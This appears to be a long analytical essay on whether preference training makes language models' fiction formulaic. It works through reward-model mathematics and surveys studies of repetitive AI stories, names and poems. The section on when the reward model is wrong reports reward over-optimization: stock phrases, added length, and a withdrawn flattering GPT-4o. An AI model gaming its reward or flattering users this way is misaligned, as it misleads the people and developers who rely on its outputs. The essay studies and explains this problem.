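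The artists had expected Americans' tastes to be diverse, but wrote in a reply to a letter, published by Dia, that the poll contradicted this. But a poll like this can understate diversity, because a tally of the most popular answers leaves out answers like "it depends". According to the summary in Dia's *USA's Most Wanted*, people who took more interest in art were less likely to have a firm favourite type of painting and more likely to say that their opinion depended on several things.

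*People's Choice Literature* (Comitta, 2025) repeats the experiment with two novels based on a national poll about fiction. One contains "everything that received the most votes in each question" (Comitta, quoted in Kirkus Reviews), and the other contains whatever received the fewest votes or none. The wanted novel is a thriller in which a Californian woman whose brother has been kidnapped teams up with a handsome FBI agent against a technology tycoon. The unwanted one is, among other things, a Christmas novel told in letters.

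Both projects combined the winning answer for each feature, which can produce something nobody requested. Suppose one reader wants a thriller set in California with no love story, another wants a thriller set in Scotland with a love story, and a third wants a comedy set in California with a love story. A thriller, a Californian setting and a love story each win two to one, but no reader asked for a book with all three.

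Preference training differs here because raters judge whole answers, so they could mark a picture down if Washington and the deer looked absurd together. The novel is also an imperfect test of the poll. Comitta also drew on *The Bestseller Code* and existing bestsellers, according to Three Percent's podcast *Tom Comitta and "People's Choice Literature"*, and wrote about a quarter of the text with help from an AI model, according to Compact. The "Most Wanted" works therefore illustrate the editor's problem of having one slot to fill, but they are poor evidence about what a reward model would score highly.

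### How training magnifies a small preference

A language model doesn't literally have one slot. It assigns a probability to every possible answer, so in principle it could write each group's favourite some of the time. Whether it does depends on what the training maximizes. In the standard method, this is

average reward − β × divergence from the base model.

The reward is the reward model's score. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure that Jing and colleagues used for novelty, applied here to the difference between the trained model's probabilities and the base model's. The number β sets the price of moving away from the base model. (If the starting point is a fine-tuned version of the base model, as it usually is, the algebra is the same.)

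For one request, let b(y) be the base model's probability of giving answer y, p(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The divergence is the sum, over all answers, of p(y) × ln(p(y) ÷ b(y)). If p is the best possible choice, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The marginal value of probability must therefore be the same for every answer:

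r(y) − β × ln(p(y) ÷ b(y)) − β = a constant.

Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = b(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z,

where exp is the exponential function and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(reward ÷ β) and then rescales. Direct preference optimization aims at the same solution.

Suppose the base model is equally likely to write a romance or a ghost story, and the romance earns 0.5 more reward. At a β of 0.1, the odds in favor of the romance become exp(0.5 ÷ 0.1) = exp(5), or about 148 to 1, so the model will write the romance 99.3 per cent of the time.

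A gap of 0.5 is a mild preference. Under the usual assumption for reward models, the odds of a rater choosing one answer over another are exp(reward gap). Since exp(0.5) is about 1.65, 62 per cent of raters choose the romance. The table shows how this 62–38 split changes with β.

| β | Odds of romance over ghost story | Share of romances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 to 1 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
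| 0.1 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

At a β of 1, the model writes romances as often as raters choose them. Lower values exaggerate the majority. (Only the ratio matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.)

The penalty for leaving the base model permits such a large change because it is smaller than the gain in reward. When the base model is split evenly between two stories, writing only one of them produces a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69, so the penalty is 0.069 at a β of 0.1. Always writing the romance raises the average reward by 0.25. The penalty is much better at preventing answers that the base model would almost never give, such as gibberish that happens to score well, than at preserving an even split between two ordinary answers.

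The formula describes the end point of training, and a real run may stop well before it. The formula also applies to whole answers. Thousands of different romances could have the same reward, and the model would then keep writing all of them in their original proportions to one another. The ghost stories would nearly vanish, but the romances wouldn't necessarily become more alike.

### A bonus for familiar text

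If the romance and the ghost story had equal rewards, the formula would leave the base model's even split alone. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that equally good answers often don't get equal rewards, because raters favour familiar, predictable text. They call this typicality bias, and they model it as

reward = true usefulness + α × ln b(y).

The base model's probability b(y) serves as the measure of familiarity, since that model learned to predict an enormous amount of ordinary text. The number α is the strength of the bias. (The full equation has another term that is the same for every answer to a request, so it cancels out.) Substituting this reward into the solution above gives

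p(y) ∝ b(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness ÷ β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If the answers are equally useful, the trained model simply raises the base probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them.

For example, a base model might set 60 per cent of its stories in a lighthouse, 30 per cent at a railway station and 10 per cent on a submarine. If α is twice β, the power is 3. Cubing these shares and rescaling them to total 100 per cent gives about 88.5, 11.1 and 0.4 per cent. Submarine stories fall from one in ten to one in 244, although raters thought them just as good as the others apart from the familiarity bonus.

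To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that had equal correctness ratings. The answer that was more predictable under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. When the two answers differed in predictability by one standard deviation, the more predictable one had about a 59 per cent chance of being rated more helpful, or odds of 1.42 to 1.47.

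The researchers also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. The preferred answer was the more predictable one 54 to 62 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance. This evidence is weaker because they could not match these pairs on correctness, and because GPT-4 rather than people rated the answers in one of the datasets.

Even in the main test, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A predictable answer may be better organized or easier to read, and a rater who prefers it for that reason isn't biased. Raters also tend to like longer answers, which may be more predictable per word, and the main regression does not include length. HelpSteer measures helpfulness, and people may want more surprise from a ghost story than from instructions for resetting a router.

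The estimates of α can't go straight into the formula either, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. With a β of 0.1, putting 0.57 directly into the formula gives a power of 6.7. But if all the answers are 300 tokens long, the per-token average is the whole answer's log-probability divided by 300, so the power is 1 + 0.57 ÷ (300 × 0.1), or about 1.02, which hardly sharpens the distribution. For 20-token jokes it would be about 1.3. The measurement is decent evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't show that it is strong enough to explain mode collapse in stories.

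The assumption that raters always prefer more probable text is probably too simple as well. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier research in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the probability range. It finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases the model's preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. This is little evidence against a bias in human raters, since developers train a model to write what raters like, not to share their preferences. But it does mean that writing predictable prose is weak evidence of preferring it.

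Typicality bias can also amplify only differences that already exist in the base model's probabilities. If the model used ten settings equally often, raising their probabilities to any power would leave them equal.

### One reward model for raters who disagree

The editor in the magazine example knew which group each reader belonged to, but a reward model usually lacks this information. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. It proves that, with enough data on randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model will rank answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons each answer wins against the alternatives.

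The compromise wins 60, 65 and 75 per cent of comparisons against the magazine's three favourites, an average of about 67 per cent. If readers choose at random between stories they rate equally, the largest group's favourite wins an average of 50 per cent. The reward model therefore ranks the compromise first, and would do so whether readers rated it 4 or 8.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of US government aid for low-income students. After training on customers' choices, the chatbot mentions the grants less often. The majority gains a little, while students who need the money lose a great deal. The equivalent in fiction would be losing a strange story that a few readers adore and most find mildly annoying.

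Borda count still ranks answers by their average value to people if individual tastes vary around that average in the same way for every answer. Ignoring how strongly people feel can also be safer than letting a few fanatics decide. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone.

They also trained reward models on real data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Each model then scored pairs of safe and harmful answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3.7 per cent for the model trained only on harmlessness. For a model trained on both sets, the figure was 25.1 per cent, although neither group of raters had been asked to balance the two goals.

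*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much a population can lose when a developer trains a model for a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any model could achieve to the average the training method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up, on average, with half the satisfaction the best model would give them.

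An example based on one of their proofs shows where the loss comes from. Suppose that a fifth of readers get a satisfaction of 1 from a strange story and 0 from any ordinary one, while everyone else gets 0.1 from each ordinary story and 0 from the strange one. Average satisfaction is then 0.2 for the strange story and 0.08 for an ordinary one. Readers choose somewhat at random, but more reliably when they care more, so the strange story's fans pick it 99.3 per cent of the time and the others pick an ordinary story 62 per cent of the time. The strange story wins almost exactly half its comparisons, just as an ordinary story does against another ordinary one. The reward model therefore scores them about the same, even though the strange story gives 2.5 times as much satisfaction on average. If its fans were 19 per cent of readers instead of 20, it would win slightly less than half its comparisons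 and rank last.

In general, the loss depends on how reliably people choose the option they like better, which Gölz and colleagues measure with a number that can be called s. (Their symbol for it is β, but it has nothing to do with the β above.) At the reliability in the example, s is 5. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(s ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−s) ÷ (1 − e^−s),

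which is about 2.5 when s is 5. RLHF can do worse. Its distortion is at most the square of that figure, about 6.4, if the model can move as far as it likes from the base model. If it has to stay close, the distortion can grow exponentially with s, and it has no upper limit under some ways of choosing which pairs people compare. An alternative called Nash learning trains a model to win at least half its comparisons against any rival that stays equally close to the base model. It achieves the 2.5.

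These are worst cases, and typical losses may be far smaller. A method can also reduce distortion without increasing variety. If there were no limit on how far training could move the model, Nash learning would give the magazine's readers the compromise story every time, because no other story beats it.

Small changes in how developers ask raters to compare answers can reverse a reward model's ranking. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4, in which a large majority of raters preferred the GPT-4 type. When raters chose between one of each, the reward model correctly scored the GPT-4 answer higher. When they chose from one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it scored the GPT-3.5 answer higher. If 70 per cent of raters prefer the GPT-4 type but split their votes evenly among three nearly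 identical answers, each gets about 23 per cent, while the short answer gets 30. This format penalizes answers for having near-duplicates, so it could favour an unusual story that few people like.

### When the reward model is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that the reward model records raters' choices accurately. A real one makes mistakes, and training can exploit them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized a language model against those, and scored the results with the gold model. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

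One way to optimize is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest reward. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that the improvement in the gold score follows

improvement = d × (a − c × d),

where d is the square root of the divergence from the base model, and a and c depend on the reward model's size and training data. If a is 1 and c is 0.25, the improvement peaks at a d of 2. At a d of 4 the answers are no better than the base model's, even though the smaller reward model gives them much higher scores. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. In reinforcement learning, the penalty for divergence did little more than stop training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

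Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far it makes sense to optimize with a given amount of data. They find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and ln M),

where K is the permitted divergence and M is the number of comparisons. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, this rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so it raises the achievable improvement by only about 41 per cent. It also doubles the divergence that the data can support. More data therefore makes the reward model more trustworthy, but it gives a developer reason to move further from the base model, which could leave less variety.

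Over-optimization can create a formula that raters never wanted. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert lists signs of it in early chatbots, including stock openings such as "Certainly!", repetition and constant apologies. Length is a common example. People often prefer a fuller answer, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and training keeps adding words after they stop helping.

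New ratings can help distinguish reward model error from the other causes. If raters prefer the formulaic answer to a more varied alternative, the formula may reflect a compromise or a taste for the familiar. If they don't, the reward model has probably predicted their preferences incorrectly. But the test can miss some failures. Lambert notes that A/B testers preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, although expert testers had said before its release that it "felt off".

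### When variety survives

The formula for the best p(y) applies to each request separately, so if readers reveal their tastes in the request, each of the magazine's groups can get a story it rates 9. The pressure towards sameness affects only what the request leaves open. "Write me a story" leaves almost everything open, and even a request for a ghost story set on a submarine leaves open the names, the imagery and the ending.

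Within a single request, the base model's variety can also survive if β is large compared with the differences in reward. Raters might prefer unfamiliar text, which would make α negative. If α were minus half of β, the power would be 0.5, and the lighthouse, station and submarine shares would change from 60, 30 and 10 per cent to about 47, 33 and 19. If rewards fell with repetition, as they do for an audience that remembers earlier stories, always giving the same answer would no longer be the best policy. Competing creators may also specialize where a single producer would not.

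Variety also survives if the training doesn't maximize approval at all. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four language models to imitate people's answers to social surveys. They divided the probability that two of a model's answers to the same question matched by the probability that two people's answers did. For three of the four models, this ratio was typically between 1.6 and 2.9 before training. After training on enough human answers, it was close to 1 for all four. On programming problems, some models began with too little variety and others with too much, and both groups moved towards the human level.

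More data helps here because the target is the mix of answers people give. A model that maximizes approval has a different target, so it would still produce the compromise even with perfect information about the magazine's readers.

Imitation would lower the average rating, however. A model that wrote the three groups' favourites 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the time, without knowing who was asking, would average about 5.1, compared with 6 for the compromise, because readers would usually get another group's favourite.

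## Does preference training make language models' stories formulaic?

Researchers can test this by comparing what a model writes before and after preference training. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), by Robert Kirk and colleagues, was an influential early comparison. According to Skobelev and colleagues, it found that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied, both for the same text and across different texts. When the model followed general instructions, however, RLHF made no meaningful difference to variety. Results for summaries may not carry over to fiction, where variety matters much more.

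Later studies mostly find that a finished model's stories are more alike than a base model's. It is less clear how much of the change comes from preference training, because developers also train the base model in other ways to produce the finished one.

### One model at four stages of training

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of OLMo, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes a copy after each stage of training. The first version is the base model, the second follows supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the third follows DPO on preferences, and the fourth follows reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

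The researchers cut human stories off at 40, 60, 80 or 90 per cent of their length and had each model version finish every story five times. The stories came from *The New Yorker* (3,023 stories), guided writing workshops (230) and StoryStar, a website where anyone can post fiction (100). They then compared the models' endings with the original endings.

To measure how unevenly a story moves between topics, the researchers converted each sentence into numbers representing its meaning and calculated the distance from each sentence to the next. They then divided the standard deviation of those distances by their average. A high score means the story dwells on one subject and then jumps to another. An ending with distances of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.3 scores 0.2, while one with four distances of 1.0 scores 0. A program also labelled the main emotion of each sentence, and the table gives the percentage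 of sentences that mainly express surprise, curiosity or conflict.

| Author of the ending | Topic variation: New Yorker | Workshop | StoryStar | Charged sentences: New Yorker | Workshop | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.104 | 0.098 | 0.110 | 41.0% | 26.5% | 23.2% |
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 79.2% | 44.9% | 33.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.089 | 0.080 | 0.095 | 36.6% | 24.3% | 25.5% |
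| After DPO | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 22.0% | 20.3% | 18.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 20.7% | 19.5% | 17.3% |

On New Yorker stories, the base model's topic variation was already 8 per cent below the human level. The gap grew to 15 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 22 per cent after DPO, then stopped growing. So supervised fine-tuning, which came before any preference training, accounted for roughly half of the decline from the base model's level on New Yorker stories and all of it on workshop stories.

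Topic variation describes changes within a single story, so it doesn't directly measure any of the three kinds of sameness. Evenly paced stories could all have different plots. Even pacing also doesn't mean that the stories moved slowly, since the final model's average step between sentences was slightly longer than the human authors'.

The emotional results point more clearly to preference training. The base model wrote nearly twice as many emotionally charged sentences as the New Yorker authors. Supervised fine-tuning brought the number close to the human level, and DPO then lowered it far below that.

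The endings for different kinds of story also became more alike from one version of the model to the next. The gap between the most and least charged sources was 17.8 percentage points for human authors, about 46 for the base model and under 4 after DPO. The researchers had told the trained versions to keep each story's tone, style and voice, yet a New Yorker story and an amateur one got endings with about the same amount of conflict and surprise. Prose style converged even more. On the researchers' scale, the largest difference between sources was 0.61 for human authors and 0.01 for the final model.

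Li and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the first step of this comparison. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the other versions also received instructions. When the researchers added similar instructions to the base model's prompt, topic variation hardly changed, but stylistic variety across New Yorker endings dropped from about three times the human level to 0.7 times. Much of the apparent effect of supervised fine-tuning on style may therefore come from the prompt. The base model's New Yorker endings also averaged only 12 sentences, compared with 56 in the human-written ones, which makes its scores less reliable.

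The step from supervised fine-tuning to DPO doesn't have this problem, because both versions received the same instructions. The best evidence about that step comes from the five endings that each version wrote for the same opening. After supervised fine-tuning, the endings varied in style 83 per cent as much as the base model's. That figure fell to 37 per cent after DPO and rose slightly, to 43 per cent, after reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that DPO made the model's stories more alike, but it doesn't show which preferences were responsible, because the researchers did not vary the preference data.

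They also compared the base and finished versions of three models from other companies, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Emotional charge fell in all nine combinations of model and story source, and topic variation fell for every model. Style changed less consistently. Llama's endings for workshop and StoryStar stories became more varied after training.

### The same recipe with different data

A second study of the same model family, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), suggests that the training data matter as much as the method. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared two branches of a smaller, 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The Think branch first learned from reasoning examples written by two other AI models. The Instruct branch started from the fine-tuned Think model, then learned from a broader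 mix of sources.

Each version answered every request 16 times, and the researchers measured how much the answers differed from one another in meaning. Comparing the stages shows whether the answers became more alike. The table gives the average change over 15 tasks as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
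| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

The two branches ended up with similar amounts of variety, but the losses came at different stages. DPO removed little from the Think branch, probably because training on examples from two AI models had already removed so much. Earlier studies that Karouzos and colleagues cite attributed the loss in storytelling to DPO and the loss in reasoning to supervised fine-tuning. If the stage at which variety is lost depends on the training data, both findings could be correct for the models tested.

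One of the 15 tasks was writing stories from prompts. By a measure that counts near-duplicates as less than one story each, the base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, and the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to about 2.6. Their vocabulary didn't shrink as much, and by one measure the Think branch's word choice became much more varied, so it was describing similar things in different words.

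An AI judge nonetheless preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. A third branch, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept nearly all its variety in stories but won only about half its comparisons. The base model's variety evidently came with serious weaknesses, and some of it may not have been worth keeping. Stories can't be sorted into correct and incorrect, but on tasks with right answers the researchers could check this by comparing only the correct ones. In a programming test, 38 per cent of the loss remained, so most of the lost variety was mistakes. In a test of following instructions, 83 per cent remained.

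The DPO figures are also an imperfect measure of the effect of human approval, because the Instruct branch's preference data included comparisons that GPT models had judged. A loss of variety at this stage could therefore reflect GPT models' preferences as well as people's.

### Elias in the lighthouse

Language models do often write about lighthouse keepers. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) analyses 20,000 stories that Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model wrote in response to five open-ended requests, such as "Write a story". Just over half of the stories contained the word "lighthouse", and about a quarter had a character called Elias. 56 per cent of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

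The researchers identified 11 words and found at least one of them in 88.3 per cent of the stories. The words are "lighthouse", the names Elias, Mara and Elara, and seven occupations, including keeper, clockmaker and librarian. The study measures similarity between stories, both from the same model and from different models.

To find out where the words came from, Hamilton and Mimno counted them in published novels and in OLMo 3's training data. The table gives uses per million words.

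| Word | AI stories | Published novels | Fiction in the base model's web data | Fiction in later training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose the words for being common in AI stories, and a short story set in a lighthouse will repeat "lighthouse" more often than a novel that mentions one in passing. But neither problem could explain a name that is 900 times as common in the AI stories as in novels. The words were about as common in amateur stories on Reddit as in the novels, so models that write about Elara are following a formula of their own rather than a convention of human fiction.

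The data from later training are more revealing but inconclusive. At least one of the 11 words appeared in 3.0 per cent of the stories used in supervised fine-tuning, 8.0 per cent of those used in DPO and 10.9 per cent of those used in reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno count 3,053 such stories out of 78,958, although their figures for the three stages add up to 3,010. Most of the other 75,000 or so had nothing to do with lighthouses, and many were fan fiction about cartoons, video games and Japanese media. It is puzzling that so few stories should have so much influence.

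Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both of which are common in the other stories, and that Elias is safe by comparison. They leave testing this idea for future work.

The wording of the requests may also help explain it. When someone asks for a story about a particular cartoon character, the story features that character, so a model learns little from it about what to write when the user has no preference. A model would learn that only from very open requests, which may make up a small part of the 78,958 examples. Hamilton and Mimno found that the lighthouse stories were concentrated among generic fiction.

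A mild preference among raters could make an uncommon kind of story dominant. Under the formula for ideal preference training, when 62 per cent of raters prefer one kind of story and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that kind by 148. A pattern that began in 3.9 per cent of stories would end up in about 86 per cent, close to the 88.3 per cent in the AI stories. This shows only that a small preference could be enough to produce the pattern. Nobody has measured whether raters like lighthouses, or how often the model wrote about them just before DPO.

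The 8.0 per cent figure doesn't show that preference training makes stories formulaic, because Hamilton and Mimno counted lighthouses only in the preferred story of each pair. If the rejected stories mentioned lighthouses just as often, DPO would not have favoured them. Lighthouses may be more frequent at this stage only because the stories came from models that already wrote about them often.

Later papers treat the question as more settled than it is. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes the study as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. To establish that, someone would have to retrain the model without those 3,053 stories and see whether the name Elias disappeared.

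### Plots, metaphors, names and poems

Other studies compare finished models with human writers or with one another. They cover more kinds of writing, but they don't include earlier versions of the same models, so they can't show convergence or identify a cause.

The most detailed evidence about plot comes from Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*. They started with 10,272 published short stories and had an AI model work out a premise for each. Five other models then wrote stories of their own from the same premises. This produced 61,608 stories, including the originals, with an average length of nearly 5,000 words. An AI model answered 304 questions about each one, such as whether it had subplots and how often it jumped through time. These are some of the differences:

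| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |

The AI stories were also more alike as a group. When plotted by their answers, each model's stories lay about 17 per cent closer to their own centre than the human stories did to theirs. The five models were closer to one another than any of them was to the human authors. Of the six stories written from each premise, the human one was the most unusual 58 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance.

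Part of the gap between people and models comes from the method. Russell and colleagues looked for questions that would distinguish one source from another, which makes the groups look further apart. A premise also leaves out parts of the original story. If it didn't mention the story's subplots, the model had less reason to write any.

Even so, a 17 per cent difference in spread is modest compared with the sameness of a set of stories in which half contain a lighthouse. This is probably because the 10,272 different premises supply a lot of variety themselves; a model's habits show most when the prompt gives the least detail.

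In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), Jill Walker Rettberg and Hermann Wigers had GPT-4o-mini write 11,800 stories for more than 200 nationalities, using a prompt that specified little beyond length and nationality. According to the passage that Elkins (2026) quotes in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, the stories overwhelmingly shared one plot. The protagonist lives in a small town or returns to one, and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organizing community events. Word counts can miss this kind of similarity between plots. However, the study covers only one small model and one prompt.

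The best-known claim about similarity between models comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and also analysed some of the original data. They found one dominant metaphor, the river, and many rare ones. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the new answers and 90.2 per cent of the older ones, while weaving made up only 3.3 per cent of the older set. The original description was therefore wrong, and it understated how common the river was. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it made models look more uniform than most topics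 would.

Schaeffer and colleagues have a more serious objection to the way Jiang and colleagues measured similarity. The original study treated two answers as very similar if they scored above 0.8, and showed that answers to the same request scored much higher than answers to unrelated ones. This is to be expected, since two metaphors about time share a subject and a format. Pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 in 20 to 32 per cent of cases even when they expressed different ideas. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, which suggests that some of the similarity is real. Neither study asked people for metaphors, so it is unknown how many people would also have said that time is a river.

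Language models tend to reuse character names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. In the stories written without special instructions about names, two characters picked at random from the same model's work had, on average, a 7.3 per cent chance of sharing a name. The chance would be the same if a writer picked names evenly from a list of about 14. The figure varied widely between models. It was 3.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano and 18.8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

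The popularity of names in real life doesn't fully explain which ones the models use most. In French, Leo was the most common name both in the stories and in the civil registry, but 16.6 per cent of the characters had it, compared with 0.7 per cent of newborns. In each of the other three languages, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the five most common in the registry. A sample of human short stories would be a better baseline than a registry, because novelists don't choose names in proportion to births.

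Evidence about poetry now goes beyond a single pair of goldfish poems. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated more than 1.1 million poems with 16 models, covering 15 forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 per cent of its poems, and the Ministral models opened 16.8 per cent of theirs with "in twilight's hush".

The models can produce far more words and rhymes than they usually use. Each produced at least 9,800 different rhyming pairs, but the most common 1 per cent made up 31 to 50 per cent of all uses. In a collection of 1,442 human poems, the figure was 12 per cent. The comparison is rough, partly because the human collection is much smaller. Larger collections contain more rare pairs, so their top 1 per cent includes more pairs and tends to cover a larger share of uses.

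The poems also show that models can be repetitive in different ways. Gemma 3 models used the word "plea" in 26 to 53 per cent of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2 per cent. Someone who read only Gemma's poems would find them very repetitive, but they would not closely resemble poems from another company's models. Similarity within a model is a separate problem from similarity between models, although Elias and his lighthouse are examples of both.

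### Do models inherit their formulas from books?

In both OLMo studies, the base model was considerably more varied than its successors. It should have been about as formulaic as they were if models simply inherited their formulas from published fiction, as Jockers suggests. The base model's topics varied less than those of human writers only on New Yorker stories, and its emotional patterns were if anything too extreme. Models also could not have learned to write about characters named Elara from novels, where the name hardly appears.

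Elkins adds that the books are very diverse. Books3, a collection that Meta used to train its Llama models, includes roughly 60,000 works of fiction, from novels by Nobel Prize winners to romances, self-published erotica and Dungeons & Dragons fantasy. A model that simply reproduced this mixture should write all of these kinds of fiction. Elkins and a colleague had earlier trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 on individual authors, and the models produced distinctive voices, even for writers as unusual as Faulkner and Borges.

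Elkins hypothesizes that safety training and preference optimization may discourage conflict and transgression in current models. The early experiments differed from recent ones in the models, the prompts, the settings and how much the researchers intervened, and any of these could explain the different results.

Some of the AI formula looks like an exaggeration of what human authors already do. Most of the published short stories in Russell and colleagues' collection had no subplots, and slightly more than half had a narrator who explained the theme. Training that magnifies majority habits would produce the higher rates in AI stories, and typicality bias would push in the same direction. But magnifying majority habits can't explain why the models so often convey emotion through bodily sensations, since only 38 per cent of the human stories did so. Something after the base stage must have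 favoured this minority habit, unless the base model had already learned it from other kinds of text.

Jockers's explanation has more support if it is revised to say that models imitate AI answers instead of novels. Supervised fine-tuning also trains a model by imitation, and much of the text it imitates at that stage was written by other models. When the examples came from just two AI models, OLMo lost 62 per cent of its variety before preference training began, so imitation caused most of the loss in that branch.

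This weakens the analogy with commercial fiction but doesn't remove it. The two AI models that wrote the examples had themselves been trained, and preferences may have shaped how they wrote. If so, a model can pick up an earlier generation's approved style without any involvement from raters, much as an author can learn a formula from bestsellers without seeing sales figures. Nobody has yet traced how much of the loss of variety is passed on this way.

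Finished models don't always have too little variety, either. Skobelev and colleagues tested instruction-trained models on programming problems, not stories, and at least one model gave more varied solutions than people did.

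## Is the language model's formula the one readers pay for?

Fiction apps sell stories about billionaires, werewolves and revenge, with frequent cliffhangers. A language model asked only for "a story" often writes a gentle tale about a lighthouse keeper. The two kinds of story should look much the same if both simply reflected what people approve of.

The two formulas may differ partly because the two kinds of approval are measured differently. An app records whether someone pays for the next chapter, while a rater picks the better of two finished pieces. A cliffhanger gives readers a reason to pay but probably hurts a piece with raters, because it stops before its ending. A customer who opens a werewolf romance has also already chosen the genre, whereas the prompt "write a story" leaves it open, and a gentle story is unlikely to put anyone off. If this is right, approval could have produced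 both formulas.

The other possibility is that the model's default story is nobody's favorite. Evidence about what readers prefer, request and buy can help distinguish these explanations.

### Prose that impresses at first

The difference extends to style. Commercial romances use fairly short sentences, while models that are trying to write well can be much showier.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described this in a 2025 essay, *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, which discusses fiction by DeepSeek's R1 model and by an experimental OpenAI model trained for creative writing. The two models are unrelated, but both rely on what nostalgebraist calls "eyeball kicks", flashy phrases that catch the reader's attention. Scott Alexander quotes several in a May 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In one, a jar of laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floorboards like amber. In another, a woman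 finds her own shadow coiled under the kitchen table.

Many of these phrases join something abstract, such as absence, to something concrete, such as drinking tea. The models also repeatedly use echoes, whispers and heartbeats. When asked for another version, R1 mostly produces the same material.

Nostalgebraist guesses that naive optimization for judged literary quality produced these habits. A judge deciding quickly which of two passages is more literary may pick the one with more striking images, and training then leads the model to produce more of them, whether or not they mean anything. This would explain why two unrelated models ended up with the same style. But the models could also have picked it up from similar training text, including text by other models.

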